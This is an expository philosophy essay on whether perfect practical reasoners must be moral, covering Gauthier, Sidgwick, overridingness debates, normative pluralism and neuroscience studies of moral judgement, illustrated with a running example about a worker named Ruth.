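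- A constrained maximiser meets another with probability *r*, and they cooperate with probability *p*, which gains her an extra 1/3. She meets a straightforward maximiser with probability 1 − *r* and is exploited with probability *q*, which costs her 1/3. She can expect 1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3.
- A straightforward maximiser gains an extra 2/3 whenever he exploits someone, which happens with probability *rq*. He can expect 1/3 + 2*rq*/3.

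The constrained maximiser does better if *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* is greater than 2*rq*. Adding (1 − *r*)*q* to both sides gives *rp* > (*r* + 1)*q*, and dividing by *rq* gives Gauthier's condition:

*p*/*q* > (*r* + 1)/*r*

If half the population are constrained maximisers, *p* must be more than three times *q*. If only a tenth are, it must be more than eleven times *q*, and even if almost everyone is, it must be more than twice *q*. Suppose *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, a ratio of four. When half the population are constrained maximisers, a constrained maximiser can expect about 0.43 and a straightforward one 0.40. When only a tenth are, the figures are 0.30 and about 0.35, so straightforward maximisers do better.

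The formula also assumes that all cheats are equally easy to spot. If Ruth lies unusually well and could exploit constrained maximisers 40 per cent of the time, she could expect about 0.47 from cheating even in the first population, more than she would get by being honest. So Gauthier's argument is weakest for skilled liars, who could do the most damage.

The reasoning behind the formula also has problems. Mintoff points out that if Ruth and the stranger will each cooperate only if they expect the other to, neither can work out from knowing this what the other will do, and both may wait indefinitely for a sign. If we say instead that constrained maximisers cooperate with other constrained maximisers, the definition is circular. Richmond Campbell suggests that constrained maximisers could look for some other trait in each other, such as a readiness to return a favour.

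In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) improves the model by allowing for accidental exploitation, but still finds it defective. If everyone is choosing what kind of person to be, their choices should depend on one another, so Ruth cannot take the share of constrained maximisers as given. Franssen suggests that the argument may apply only to a single rational person who joins a population of simple rule-followers.

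Suppose Ruth does benefit from being a constrained maximiser. When the day comes, she would still be better off posting an empty box. According to MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier holds that it is rational to acquire the disposition because of its benefits, and that once a person has it, it is rational to act on it. Darwall describes a similar step in Gauthier's reasoning, from the claim that people should accept the theory of constrained maximisation to the claim that the theory is correct.

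Parfit gave a well-known counterexample to this kind of step. A robber threatens to hurt a man's children unless he opens the safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but the crazy things he does under its influence are not. In the same way, it might be rational for Ruth to become someone who posts the drill, even though posting it is irrational. Gauthier would say we should judge her choices by the disposition they express, since people who reason this way do better. But their doing better is a reason to have the disposition, which his critics already accept.

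Finally, the bargain leaves out anyone who has nothing to offer. Gauthier accepted that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. If a person can neither help Ruth nor harm her, she gains nothing by agreeing not to mistreat him. Most people think cruelty to someone so helpless is among the worst wrongs. So even if the argument succeeded completely, it would give self-interested people a reason to deal fairly with useful partners, which is only part of morality.

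### What would be enough

Of the three arguments, only Kant's would show, if it succeeded, that any perfect practical reasoner must be moral, whatever she wants and whoever she lives among. It needs a proof that a rational will must act on laws fit for everyone. Korsgaard tried to supply one, but she has not shown that valuing oneself requires valuing others. Even if Gauthier's argument succeeds, a perfect reasoner could still rationally cheat in a society where others cheat.

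All three try to show the burglar that he is going wrong by a standard he already accepts. There is a shorter argument that does not attempt this. In Broome's terms, it concerns normativity rather than rationality:

1. A perfect practical reasoner responds correctly to all the reasons she has.
2. Moral requirements always give people decisive reasons to comply.
3. So a perfect practical reasoner always complies with moral requirements.

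The argument is valid, and its first premise is acceptable to someone who believes, as Parfit and Scanlon do, that some facts about reasons do not depend on people's desires. But the burglar denies the second premise, and he may be wrong to do so without being incoherent.

Foot came to defend something close to the second premise. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), she gave up her earlier view that reasons for being moral depend on what a person happens to care about. On her new account, a wolf that eats with the pack but does not join the hunt is defective as a wolf. Foot thought that human beings need promises and justice much as wolves need to hunt together, so a person who ignores them has a defective will. She also thought that we cannot say what good practical reasoning is without bringing in this kind of goodness. If the burglar asks why he should care about being a good human being, Foot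 could reply that his not caring is part of the defect.

That reply would show at most that he has a reason not to steal. The second premise includes the much stronger claim that moral reasons are decisive. Ruth's need for money is a reason too, and if it could ever outweigh her promise, someone who made no mistakes in practical reasoning might still take the shift.

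## When morality and self-interest conflict, does reason give one answer?

The Saturday shift is a poor test of whether moral reasons are always decisive, because so little is at stake. Suppose instead that Ruth works for a firm that services lifts, and discovers that her manager has signed for an inspection that nobody carried out. The lift is in a block of flats, and its brakes are failing. If she reports him, the owners will repair the lift, but she will lose her job and about £30,000 in pay before she finds another. If she says nothing, the lift will fall and a tenant will lose a leg, but nobody will ever learn that she knew. Suppose also that, even allowing for her guilt, Ruth's life would go better if she kept quiet.

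Morally, Ruth ought to report her manager, but prudentially, she ought to keep quiet. Is there also something she ought to do overall, or what philosophers call "ought simpliciter"? If so, is it always what she morally ought to do?

### Sidgwick's dualism

Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics* (first published in 1874), looked for moral principles that careful reflection would show to be self-evident. He did not count "I ought to keep my promises" as one, because he thought it needed further justification. But two other principles seemed to him as evident as an axiom of arithmetic. One is that a person ought not to prefer a smaller good now to a greater good later. The other is that she ought not to prefer her own smaller good to someone else's greater good.

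He reached them by similar reasoning. A person's good on the whole consists of goods at different times, and the date of a good is not in itself a reason to care more about it. Ruth can reasonably prefer £100 today to £100 in ten years because she might not live to collect it, but not simply because today comes first. Likewise, universal good consists of the goods of different individuals. From "the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", nobody's good matters more than an equal good of anyone else's. If losing a leg is worse for the tenant than losing £30,000 is for Ruth, she ought to report her manager.

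These two principles do not conflict. The first is about how Ruth should treat the different parts of her life, and a complete altruist could accept it. Rational egoism is the further claim that a person's own happiness is her ultimate end, and that it would be irrational to sacrifice it to anything else. Sidgwick thought that nobody could refute this. If an egoist says that his happiness is part of what is good from the point of view of the universe, a utilitarian can ask why other people's happiness isn't equally good. But the egoist can instead say only that his happiness is the end for him, and point out that the distinction between one person and another is "real and fundamental". Ruth will live her own life and not the tenant's, and Sidgwick could not see how to prove that this makes no difference to what she should ultimately aim at. He held that both egoism and benevolence were reasonable,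 and thought this was the common-sense view.

Both could be true if doing one's duty were always in one's interest. Sidgwick considered a soldier whose duty requires him to face a certain and painful death, which he could avoid with little loss of reputation. To show that the soldier gains by dying, we would have to assume that remorse would make the rest of his life worthless, which Sidgwick found extravagant. Plato had argued that virtuous people are happier because they govern their passions by reason, whereas vicious people are controlled by theirs. Sidgwick replied that an egoist can have just as much self-control, indulging each impulse, including sympathy for others, only as far as it makes him happier.

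Sidgwick accepted that duty and happiness usually coincide in a tolerable society, but he thought experience could not show that they always do. Utilitarianism widens the gap between duty and happiness because it demands greater sacrifices than ordinary morality. A God who rewarded the dutiful would close the gap, but Sidgwick did not find it self-evident that such a God exists, and he did not think that wanting it to be true was good evidence.

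Sidgwick concluded that, unless something connects duty with self-interest, our intuitions about what is reasonable contradict each other. Reason would still support duty in ordinary cases, when the two agree. But in a recognised conflict, practical reason would be "divided against itself" and would not move a person either way. If Ruth's pity for the tenant were stronger than her fear of being poor, she would report her manager, and if it were weaker, she would not. Sidgwick did not think this made it reasonable to abandon morality, but he thought we would have to give up hope of making it completely rational. Gauthier's bargain was a later attempt to reconcile duty and self-interest.

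Hurka (2014), in *Common Themes from Sidgwick to Ewing*, argues that Sidgwick recognized only one "ought" and treated egoism and utilitarianism as rival ethical theories about what people ought to do. On this reading, moral reasoning is the whole of practical reasoning, and the conflict arises within it, though it is natural to describe the conflict as one between morality and prudence.

Hurka thinks this helps to answer sceptics who hold that people ought to do whatever best satisfies their desires. Suppose a man wants above all to be rich, and his best way to get rich is to kill a relative and inherit her money. If there is only one "ought", we have to ask whether he simply ought to kill her, and surely he ought not to. The example also seems to count against egoism, because the answer would be the same if the murder made him happy. Sidgwick may have been wrong to find egoism so compelling.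 A weaker principle, that everyone has some reason to pursue her own good, is much harder to doubt and does not contradict benevolence. Skorupski (2001) similarly counts prudence as one of many practical principles that are warranted but defeasible. It is then difficult to know how to weigh these principles against each other.

### Morality always wins

If overridingness is true, it is never rational to knowingly do what morality forbids, so Ruth ought, both morally and rationally, to report her manager.

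Sarah Stroud defended the thesis in "Moral Overridingness and Moral Theory" (1998). She doubted that we would recognise a system as a morality if people taught and understood it as something they could ignore. That seems right. A parent who tells a child that cruelty is wrong does not add that the child may ignore this. But this shows only that people have to take moral reasons into account. Ruth could take the tenant's leg very seriously and still decide that £30,000 was too much to lose.

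Stroud also thought that we have reason to hope overridingness is true, and some reason to doubt a moral theory that makes it hard to believe. *Rethinking Demandingness* (Case 2016) applies this to Peter Singer's argument that people must give to the desperately poor until they would have to sacrifice something of comparable moral importance. If people always have most reason to do their duty, and Singer is right about their duty, they have most reason to give away nearly all their spare income. Many people find that unbelievable and infer that Singer is wrong about duty. They could instead give up overridingness, but then it is less clear why a demanding morality should trouble them. Case compares such a morality to an onerous law that nobody enforces or bothers to repeal.

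Douglas Portmore gave a more direct argument in *Commonsense Consequentialism* (2011). Applied to Ruth, it runs roughly:

1. If Ruth is morally required to report her manager, she would deserve blame for freely and knowingly keeping quiet.
2. Nobody deserves blame for freely and knowingly doing what she has sufficient reason to do.
3. So if Ruth is morally required to report him, she does not have sufficient reason to keep quiet.

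The first premise is close to Darwall's account of wrongness. The second is attractive because "I had good enough reason" is normally a defence against blame, though perhaps only when the reason is of the right kind. If Ruth visits the tenant in hospital and explains about the £30,000, he can accept that keeping quiet was the sensible thing for her to do and still blame her. Portmore could reply that if the tenant really thought she had sufficient reason, he would have to stop blaming her. Someone who doubts overridingness has little reason to agree, so the argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who does not already find the second premise obvious.

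Portmore thinks non-moral reasons, such as what Ruth stands to lose, can prevent an act from being morally required. If Ruth would lose both legs by reporting her manager, she might have no duty to do it. This makes overridingness easier to believe, but it also means that we have to do part of the weighing between Ruth's interests and the tenant's before we know what her duty is.

If overridingness is true, moral reasoning takes priority over the rest of practical reasoning but doesn't replace it. Ruth still has to decide which job to apply for next, and morality may not settle that. But once she knows an option is morally wrong, no other kind of reason can justify choosing it.

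### Morality can lose

Susan Wolf's "Moral Saints" (1982) is about people whose every action is as morally good as possible. Someone who spends all her time feeding the hungry and healing the sick has no time to read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve her tennis. Wolf thought such a life would be strangely barren, and that we have reason not to aspire to it or want it for our children. She judged the saint from what she called the point of view of individual perfection, which concerns what interests it would be good for a person to have. As Finlay points out, she was not defending self-interest, and she allowed that being a saint might be in some people's interest.

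Wolf's argument is persuasive, but it does not by itself refute overridingness. A person can play the oboe without doing anything wrong, unless she has a duty to do as much good as she can. Stroud could agree with Wolf about saints and conclude that morality does not require people to be saints. Ruth would not need to be a saint to report a dangerous lift, either.

Scheffler doubts overridingness but thinks the usual arguments against it are weak. Many of them rely on the premise that morality is stringent, which he denies. Many also rely on Hume's account of moral motivation, which is open to Kant's objections. Scheffler adds that how much morality and self-interest conflict depends partly on social and political conditions. If the law made Ruth's employer pay her wages until she found another job, she could report her manager with little loss to herself. Sidgwick similarly said that a utilitarian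 would want to reform the law, and people's habits of praise and blame, until promoting the general good was clearly prudent. Such reforms would leave fewer people in Ruth's position but would not settle what someone in that position ought to do.

Dale Dorsey went further in *The Limits of Moral Authority* (2016), arguing that people are not always required to do what morality demands, and that sometimes they ought not to. In his view, Ruth has to ask both what she morally ought to do and how much reason she has to do it. With a leg at stake, she may still have to report her manager. But suppose the tenant would only break a wrist, and Ruth would lose her house and her health by reporting. Dorsey could say that keeping quiet would be morally wrong but justified.

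Portmore could agree that Ruth may keep quiet in that case, but he would say her silence is therefore not wrong. One way to choose between these descriptions is to ask whether the tenant would have a complaint. If Ruth owes him an apology for putting her house before his wrist, it is natural to say that she wronged him with good reason. If she owes him only sympathy, Portmore's description seems better. Many people in her position would feel they owed an apology, which gives Dorsey some support, although people also apologise for harm they were entitled to cause.

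On this second answer, the relation between moral and practical reasoning depends on why moral reasons matter. In *On Scepticism About Ought Simpliciter*, Brown (2023) discusses Dorsey's 2013 argument that moral reasons are not themselves a kind of practical reason, and that morality matters because we have practical reason to follow it. Brown objects that we could then, in principle, understand what morality is without giving it any role in deciding what to do. He prefers to treat moral reasons as a class of practical reasons. Saying that Ruth morally ought to report her manager then means that she ought to do so if only moral considerations count. This makes moral reasoning part of practical reasoning, but leaves open how often other practical reasons can outweigh moral ones.

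### No overall verdict

The philosopher David Copp argues that neither side can win because there is no overall "ought". He starts from a story in Plato's *Republic*, in which a shepherd called Gyges finds a ring that makes him invisible, and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take his throne. Copp (1997), in *The Ring of Gyges*, supposes that Gyges ought to kill the king as far as self-interest is concerned but morally ought not to. Could some further standard settle the matter? Copp argues that it could not:

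1. Suppose that a standard, S, settles what Gyges ought to do overall. S must then be more important than morality, self-interest and every other standard.
2. A standard can be more important only as judged by some standard. Call that standard R.
3. If R is S itself, S is merely endorsing itself. That proves nothing, since morality also ranks morality first, and self-interest ranks self-interest first.
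4. If R is a different standard, its verdict settles the matter only if R is more important than S. But then S is not the most important standard, as we supposed it was.
5. We would also need another standard to establish the importance of R, and the same problem would arise again.
6. So no standard can be supreme, and there is nothing that Gyges ought to do overall.

Copp considers whether R and S might be equally important, and answers that they could be equal only according to some third standard. On his view, Ruth morally ought to report her manager and prudentially ought not to, and there is no further fact about what she ought to do.

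In *The Wrong Answer to an Improper Question?* (2010), Copp thinks that asking whether something makes sense is always asking for a particular kind of justification. His example is a string quartet in which Beethoven moves from a minor to a major key near the end. If a powerful man had threatened to have Beethoven killed for doing so, the change might have made sense aesthetically but not as a way of staying alive.

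Evan Tiffany reaches a similar conclusion from the variety of reasons people give, which include desires, laws, beauty and etiquette as well as morality. How a person combines these reasons is a fact about her psychology, but how she should combine them depends on the standpoint from which we ask, and Tiffany thinks many standpoints are legitimate. Ruth can still side with morality wholeheartedly, as a fan supports a hockey team without thinking some deep truth requires it. Tiffany calls this an existential choice. Views like Copp's and Tiffany's are known as normative pluralism.

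In *Skepticism about Ought Simpliciter*, Baker asks what an overall "ought" could even mean. Ruth's difficulty is that she already has too many oughts, and another seems only to add to the conflict. Philosophers say that the overall "ought" overrides or trumps the rest, but these are metaphors. If they mean that Ruth ought to follow it, we have to ask which "ought" that is. If they mean that it will move her to act, a strong enough desire could do the same. Calling it the "all things considered" ought does not help either, since two people can consider the same things and weigh them differently.

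If these philosophers are right, moral reasoning is one of several kinds of reasoning about what to do, each with its own answer. It doesn't override the others or combine with them to produce a single verdict.

### Can pluralists explain deliberation?

Owen McLeod objects to the second step of Copp's argument. He suggests that one standard may simply be the most important, without any standard making it so. Baker accepts this as a reply to Copp and observes that many philosophers already believe in basic normative facts that have no explanation. The reply is fair, but it leaves open what it means for a standard to be the most important.

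Brown tries to explain this by the purpose of the overall "ought", which is to settle what to do without choosing arbitrarily. Only a judgement about what she ought to do overall commits a person to acting on it. Ruth can accept that prudentially she ought to keep quiet without being committed to keeping quiet, so her two judgements do not conflict until she asks how much each consideration matters. This also helps with Baker's objection that if every social code contributes to the overall "ought", the Mafia's code gives its members real reasons to torture informers. Brown can say that we understand what the code requires without being committed to doing it.

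Brown admits to assuming a close connection between overall judgements and action. The connection need not be so close that judging is the same as deciding, so Silverstein's lunch case does not refute him. But Baker could still ask why a judgement's role in a person's thinking should show that there is anything for it to be right about.

Other critics point to cases in which the right choice seems obvious. Suppose that reporting the lift would cost Ruth only £30. It seems absurd to say only that she morally ought to report it and prudentially ought not to. The pluralist Mathias Sagdahl replies that morality and self-interest usually agree in such cases, because people who let others suffer terribly to save a trivial sum tend to do badly themselves. On this view, Ruth ought to report the lift from every standpoint, so we don't need a further one. He also considers someone who must either pay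 $200,000 or let everyone in the Falkland Islands die, and suggests that either choice may be rationally acceptable. In *Normative Pluralism Worthy of the Name Is False* (2016), Case asks what Sagdahl would say if the price were $3,000.

Pluralists also have to say which standards count. Case uses Dorsey's example of a society of satanic grave robbers with its own constitution. If every coherent standard gives people reasons, that constitution does too, and so do standards of rudeness and self-destruction. People would then have reasons on every side of every choice, which Case thinks amounts to having no reasons at all. Copp avoids this by counting only standards that help people with certain problems, such as living together peacefully. But Tiffany asks why living together peacefully should count as a problem to be solved, when an anarchist might say that order is one. It is hard to see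 how Copp could answer without saying that some problems simply matter more.

Another objection to pluralism is that it makes deliberation unintelligible. Suppose Ruth knows what she ought to do morally and what she ought to do prudentially, but still lies awake wondering what she ought to do. She seems to be looking for an answer, and pluralists say there isn't one. Baker replies that Ruth knows all the relevant facts and that her problem is practical, because she can't follow both oughts and has to choose. Risberg's distinction between what one ought to do and what to do makes this reply easier to accept, since deciding what to do may not be a search for a truth.

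So the complaint is overstated, but pluralism does change how Ruth can judge her own choice. If Ruth keeps quiet, she may conclude years later that she gave the money too much weight. On Tiffany's view, she has only switched from siding with self-interest to siding with morality. As Brown points out, pluralists cannot say that she failed to do what mattered most overall. People do seem to make and discover mistakes of this kind, and it would take a strong argument to show that they never do.

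Case's best objection uses an example in which nobody has to sacrifice anything. He gives Gyges a third option, which is to win the throne honestly in a public magic contest. Ruth could have a similar option if there were a confidential telephone line for reporting dangerous lifts:

| | Keep quiet | Report openly | Report confidentially |
|---|---|---|---|
| For Ruth | Good | Bad | Good |
| Morally | Bad | Good | Good |

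Surely Ruth ought to use the telephone line, even though morality alone does not favour it over reporting openly and self-interest alone does not favour it over keeping quiet. So this "ought" seems to be neither moral nor prudential. A pluralist might reply that it seems so only to people who care about both morality and self-interest, and that someone who cared only about himself would see no reason to prefer either keeping quiet or using the telephone. Case answers that if moral reasons really are reasons, it is irrational to ignore them.

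Copp may be able to accept much of this. In a note to his 1997 article, he allows that an option can be best, without qualification, if all the special kinds of reason favour it. But then the idea of an overall verdict cannot be incoherent, and he has to explain why there should never be one when the reasons conflict. A choice between a leg and £30 looks like a conflict with a clear answer, and a choice between a leg and £30,000 probably has one too. Other conflicts may have no answer, and Sidgwick's soldier may face one of them.

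## Does the mind use separate machinery for moral thought?

When Ruth weighs a tenant's leg against £30,000, her mind compares the two, whether or not there is a correct answer. According to the mechanism claim, she does this with the same mental processes that she would use to choose between two jobs. Psychologists call such processes domain-general because they serve many kinds of task, whereas a domain-specific process serves only one.

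Nobody disputes that moral thought shares some machinery with other thought. Ruth uses the same capacity for memory to recall what her manager signed and to plan a holiday. The disagreement is about whether any part of her mind works only on moral questions.

### Moral grammar

The legal scholar John Mikhail and the psychologist Marc Hauser think the mind has some machinery specifically for moral thought. They compare moral judgement to grammar, following a suggestion by the political philosopher John Rawls. Hauser, Young and Cushman, in *Reviving Rawls’s Linguistic Analogy*, introduce the comparison with a rule about contractions. English speakers say "Frank is more foolish than Joe is", but not "Frank is more foolish than Joe's". Nobody teaches children this rule and few adults could state it, yet young children never break it. Linguists who follow Noam Chomsky infer that children are born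 with principles that limit which grammars they can learn.

The argument about morality is similar:

1. People can judge an endless variety of new acts, so they cannot be relying on a list of verdicts. They must apply principles to the parts of an act, such as who did it, to whom, with what intention and with what result.
2. People often cannot say what these principles are.
3. Children make such judgements although nobody has taught them the principles, and their experience is too limited for them to work the principles out.
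4. So children must have some of the principles from the start.

The first step is plausible, since people judge the same blow differently when only the roles change. They condemn a mother who hits her three-year-old son for no reason, but if he hits her for no reason, they assume that he is frustrated.

The claim about children is harder to establish. Mikhail points out that three- and four-year-olds distinguish deliberate from accidental harm. But parents constantly talk about this difference ("she didn't mean to"), and children also need the distinction outside morality, for instance to tell a skilful throw from a lucky one. Hauser and colleagues themselves leave open whether children judge fairness and harm without instruction.

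The comparison with language also requires that some moralities be impossible to learn. Innate principles help a child learn a language because they rule out most of the grammars that would fit what she hears. Hauser and colleagues expect cultures to differ in the exceptions they make to universal principles, and mention societies in which a family must kill a wife caught in adultery. If exceptions can be that large, it is hard to think of a moral rule that a child could not learn.

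Hauser and colleagues distinguish a weak version of their view from a strong one. In the weak version, the mind must analyse who did what, and why, before emotion or reasoning can produce a verdict. Almost anyone can accept this, even someone who thinks people use the same analysis to follow a football match. In the strong version, the analysis produces the verdict by itself, and emotion only follows. Losing her emotions would then change how a person behaves but not what she judges to be wrong. Patients with damage to emotional areas of the brain do judge some harmful acts differently, which seems to count against the strong version.

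### Looking for cheats

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby looked for a more limited mechanism, using a puzzle that Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards must be turned over to check the rule "If a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other." The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people choose A alone, or A and 4. Usually fewer than a third of people get the right answer when the rule merely describes something.

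Now suppose Ruth's employer has a rule: "If a worker takes double pay, she must have worked on Saturday." One side of each card shows whether a worker took double pay, and the other shows whether she worked on Saturday. People readily see that they should check the worker who took the money and the worker who stayed at home. With rules like this, which allow a benefit only to those who meet a requirement, around two-thirds to three-quarters of people typically choose correctly.

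Familiarity does not seem to explain the difference. In experiments Cosmides published in 1989, students read about an invented tribe in which a man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his face. About three-quarters chose correctly when they read that cassava was a privilege of married men and the tattoo a sign of marriage. Only about a quarter did when the rule merely described where tattooed men lived.

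Better logic does not explain this result either. Cosmides also reversed the rule to "If a man has a tattoo, he eats cassava root." Logically, people should now check the men with tattoos and the men who are not eating cassava. Most people still looked for cheats, checking the men who were eating it and the men without tattoos. Cosmides and Tooby concluded that people have an evolved mechanism for detecting cheats, since people benefit from exchanging favours only if they can avoid those who take without giving.

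Other psychologists have explained the results with less specialised machinery. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed that people learn a general pattern for permissions, which covers any rule that sets a condition on doing something. This would explain why people also do well with safety rules, such as "If you clean up blood, you must wear gloves", where nobody is cheating. Cosmides and Tooby attribute that success to a second mechanism that deals with hazards. Dan Sperber and colleagues improved people's choices even with some purely descriptive rules, by making cases that would break the rules more relevant.

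Even if Cosmides and Tooby are right, a person can detect a cheat without judging that the cheat has done wrong. A conductor on a segregated bus could pick out passengers breaking the seating rules while thinking the rules wicked and the passengers admirable. The mechanism would help people notice when moral rules are broken, but it would work just as well for immoral rules.

### The search for a moral area

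If the mind had machinery only for morality, some part of the brain might be active only in moral thought. Neuroscientists have looked for such a part using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of nerve cell activity. *Where in the brain is morality?* (Young and Dungan, 2012) reviews this research. In the early experiments, people read sentences such as "We break the law when necessary" and "Stones are made of water", and researchers looked for areas that responded more to the moral ones. They repeatedly found areas also involved in emotion or in thinking about other people's minds.

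One of these areas is the right temporoparietal junction, towards the back of the head above the ear. It responds when people think about what somebody else believes or intends. In one experiment, researchers briefly disrupted it with magnetic pulses, and participants judged failed attempts to harm someone more leniently, because they gave less weight to the intention and more to the fact that nobody was hurt. So the area contributes to moral judgement, but people also use it when no moral question is involved, such as when they guess where a friend will look for her keys.

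Young and Dungan conclude that moral judgement draws on areas throughout the brain and that there may be no specifically moral area. To count as one, an area would have to serve only moral judgements, and all of them, from murder to disloyalty. They found no candidate, and they contrast this with face recognition, for which neuroscientists have a candidate area, though a disputed one. This does not prove that there is no moral area, but the early researchers had designed their experiments to find one.

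### Lives and money

In *Moral Judgments Recruit Domain-General Valuation Mechanisms*, Shenhav and Greene (2010) asked whether people value lives in the way they value money. They scanned participants' brains during a task about rescues. Participants imagined captaining a rescue boat on its way to save one drowning person when they heard that a larger group was in danger elsewhere, and considered whether they should change course. The researchers varied the size of the group and the chance of saving it. With ten people and a 40 per cent chance, changing course would save four of them on average.

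Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a low, central area at the front of the brain, tracked this combination of number and probability, as it does when people consider gambles for money. In the Harvard Gazette (2010), Shenhav suggested that people make life-and-death decisions with brain structures that first evolved for basic choices, such as how to get calories.

People can care different amounts about the same expected number of lives, however, so Ugazio, Grueschow and colleagues (2021), in *Neuro-computational foundations of moral preferences*, estimated each person's own values. They scanned 25 students in Zurich. In a financial task, the students chose between 20 Swiss francs today and up to 120 francs after a delay of up to 180 days. In a moral task, they decided whether to end a coma patient's life support so that doctors could use the organs to save between one and ten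 other people. The patient's past ranged from no criminal record to serial murder.

The same kind of equation described both sets of choices:

- value of the later payment = amount / (1 + *K* × *T*)
- value of saving the group = number of lives / (1 + *K* × *D*)

*T* is how long the delay feels to the student, and *D* is a score for the patient's deservingness, based on the student's own ratings. *K* measures how strongly the student discounts for delay or deservingness, and each student has a separate *K* for each task. If *K* is 0.04 and *T* is 25, a payment of 60 francs is worth 60 / (1 + 1), or 30 francs today. If *K* is 0.1 and *D* is 20, six lives count as 6 / (1 + 2), or two. The equations accounted for about 98 per cent of the variation in the financial choices and 96 per cent in the moral ones.

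But the value of money was associated with activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, while the value of sparing the patient was associated with activity in the right temporoparietal junction and two other areas. Students who discounted steeply for delay did not tend to discount steeply for deservingness (the correlation was −0.05). Ugazio and colleagues conclude that the brain values lives and money in at least partly distinct "currencies".

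The researchers acknowledge that the experiment cannshow that the difference is a moral one, because only the moral task involved other people and medicine. A further experiment could test whether involving other people explains the difference by asking the students to choose a present for a friend, which need not raise a moral question. The activity associated with the value of saving the larger group was not significantly stronger than the corresponding activity for money, so part of the moral calculation may be general.

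### Pooling the scans

Individual brain-scanning studies are usually small, so researchers combine them and look for brain areas where many report activity. *Distinct neural networks of task engagement and choice response* (Ambrase, Müller and colleagues, 2024) pooled 149 studies with 3,625 participants and compared moral decisions with decisions under risk, where people know the odds, and under ambiguity, where they do not.

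In the main comparison, four brain areas were consistently active across 48 moral experiments with 1,062 participants. Other research links all four to social thinking. None of them overlapped with the areas found for risk or ambiguity, although those two sets partly overlapped with each other. At first sight, this is good evidence for separate machinery.

The design of the experiments weakens it considerably. A scan shows activity in one task compared with another. Suppose we scan Ruth while she decides whether to report the lift, and subtract her activity while she decides which bus to take. Whatever she uses for both decisions cancels out. Of the 48 moral experiments, 41 subtracted a non-moral decision. Only 9 of the 24 risk experiments and 13 of the 27 ambiguity experiments subtracted another decision, while the rest subtracted something simpler, such as resting or pressing a button on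 instruction. So most of the moral experiments removed the general machinery's activity from their results. Only seven used a simpler comparison, which was too few for a separate analysis.

Ambrase and colleagues also pooled experiments that compared the options people chose, such as sacrificing one person versus refusing to, or gambling versus playing safe. Across all three kinds of decision, bolder choices were associated with activity in the caudate nuclei, which help to process rewards. Almost a third of the evidence for this came from moral experiments. But the 20 moral experiments of this type, analysed alone, showed no consistent activity anywhere, so they only weakly support the idea of a shared reward system.

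Fu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Moral Judgment in Dilemma Versus Non‐Dilemma Contexts*, tested whether different moral tasks engage any of the same brain areas. They combined 22 articles on dilemmas (713 participants) and 28 on plainer questions, such as whether it is wrong to kill someone for money (755 participants). Both kinds of task engaged the medial prefrontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction on both sides, among other areas. Dilemmas engaged the temporoparietal junction more, and the plainer questions engaged the ventromedial prefrontal cortex more, although Fu and colleagues used a lenient statistical threshold for these differences.

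The shared areas partly meet Young and Dungan's condition that a moral area should serve all moral judgements, but they fail the condition that it should serve nothing else. When Fu and colleagues compared their map with a large database of scans, it resembled the maps for thinking about beliefs and mental states as well as the one for "moral".

### What a location can show

Two tasks that activate the same brain area do not necessarily involve the same computation. Even the smallest block of tissue that a scanner can distinguish contains a huge number of nerve cells. Ambrase and colleagues note that one area might contain separate groups of cells for different kinds of decision, which fMRI could not tell apart.

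Researchers who agree that a brain area is active can still disagree about what it does. Some think the right temporoparietal junction handles attention to anything unexpected, and responds to other people's thoughts only because these are often surprising. Young and her collaborators tested this with stories about expected and unexpected events, some mental and some physical. The area responded more to mental events than to physical ones, but no more to unexpected events than to expected ones. We can learn more about the area's computation from experiments like this than from a map of brain activity, because they vary the features the area is thought to respond to.

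A difference in brain location doesn't reliably show a difference in mechanism either. Ugazio and colleagues found moral and monetary values in different places, but both followed the same kind of equation. Their result counts against the mechanism claim if the claim means that Ruth uses the same brain tissue to value lives and money, but supports it if the claim means that she values them in the same way. The second meaning matters more to someone who wants to build a model of human thinking.

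### Greene's two processes

Greene's dual-process theory of moral judgement starts from a pair of cases that philosophers call the trolley problem. In both, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In one case, you can pull a switch that diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, you can stop it only by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. Most people would pull the switch, but only a minority would push the man, although each act kills one person and saves five.

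Greene thinks that an automatic emotional response turns people against harming someone up close, while slower, controlled reasoning leads them to favour saving more lives. On his account, thinking about pushing the man triggers both, while thinking about pulling the switch mainly triggers the reasoning. In an early brain-scanning experiment with nine people, Greene and colleagues found more activity in areas associated with emotion for "personal" dilemmas like the footbridge than for others.

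Greene (2004) then studied 38 people's responses to personal dilemmas, including ones that people find hard. In one hard dilemma, a mother hiding with other villagers from enemy soldiers must decide whether to smother her crying baby so that the soldiers don't find and kill everyone. Brain areas that help with abstract reasoning and self-control were more active in the hard dilemmas, and when people accepted the harm to save more people. In a later experiment, a distracting second task slowed people down when they accepted the harm but not when they refused it.

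Neither process is specifically moral. Ruth uses the same combination of impulse and control when she wants a third biscuit but thinks about her teeth. This fits Greene's view that morality is unified by its function.

The contrast between emotion and reasoning is too crude, though. Knowing that five is more than one does not move anybody to act, so the process that leads people to favour saving five must also involve caring about lives. The process that leads people to object to pushing must involve some analysis, because their objections depend on details. People object more when the agent uses the force of his own body, and when the victim's death is a means of saving the others rather than a side effect.

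### Values for actions and values for outcomes

Fiery Cushman, who wrote with Hauser on moral grammar, proposed a more exact division in 2013. It comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an animal or a program can learn from rewards and punishments. One system stores a value for each action in each situation, while the other predicts what each action will lead to and values the outcomes.

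An experiment with rats shows the difference. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then let it eat until it wants no more and put it back in the cage. If it were choosing by outcomes, it would leave the lever alone, since it no longer wants the food. Under some conditions rats do this, but under others they keep pressing, because pressing has acquired a value that does not depend on what it now produces.

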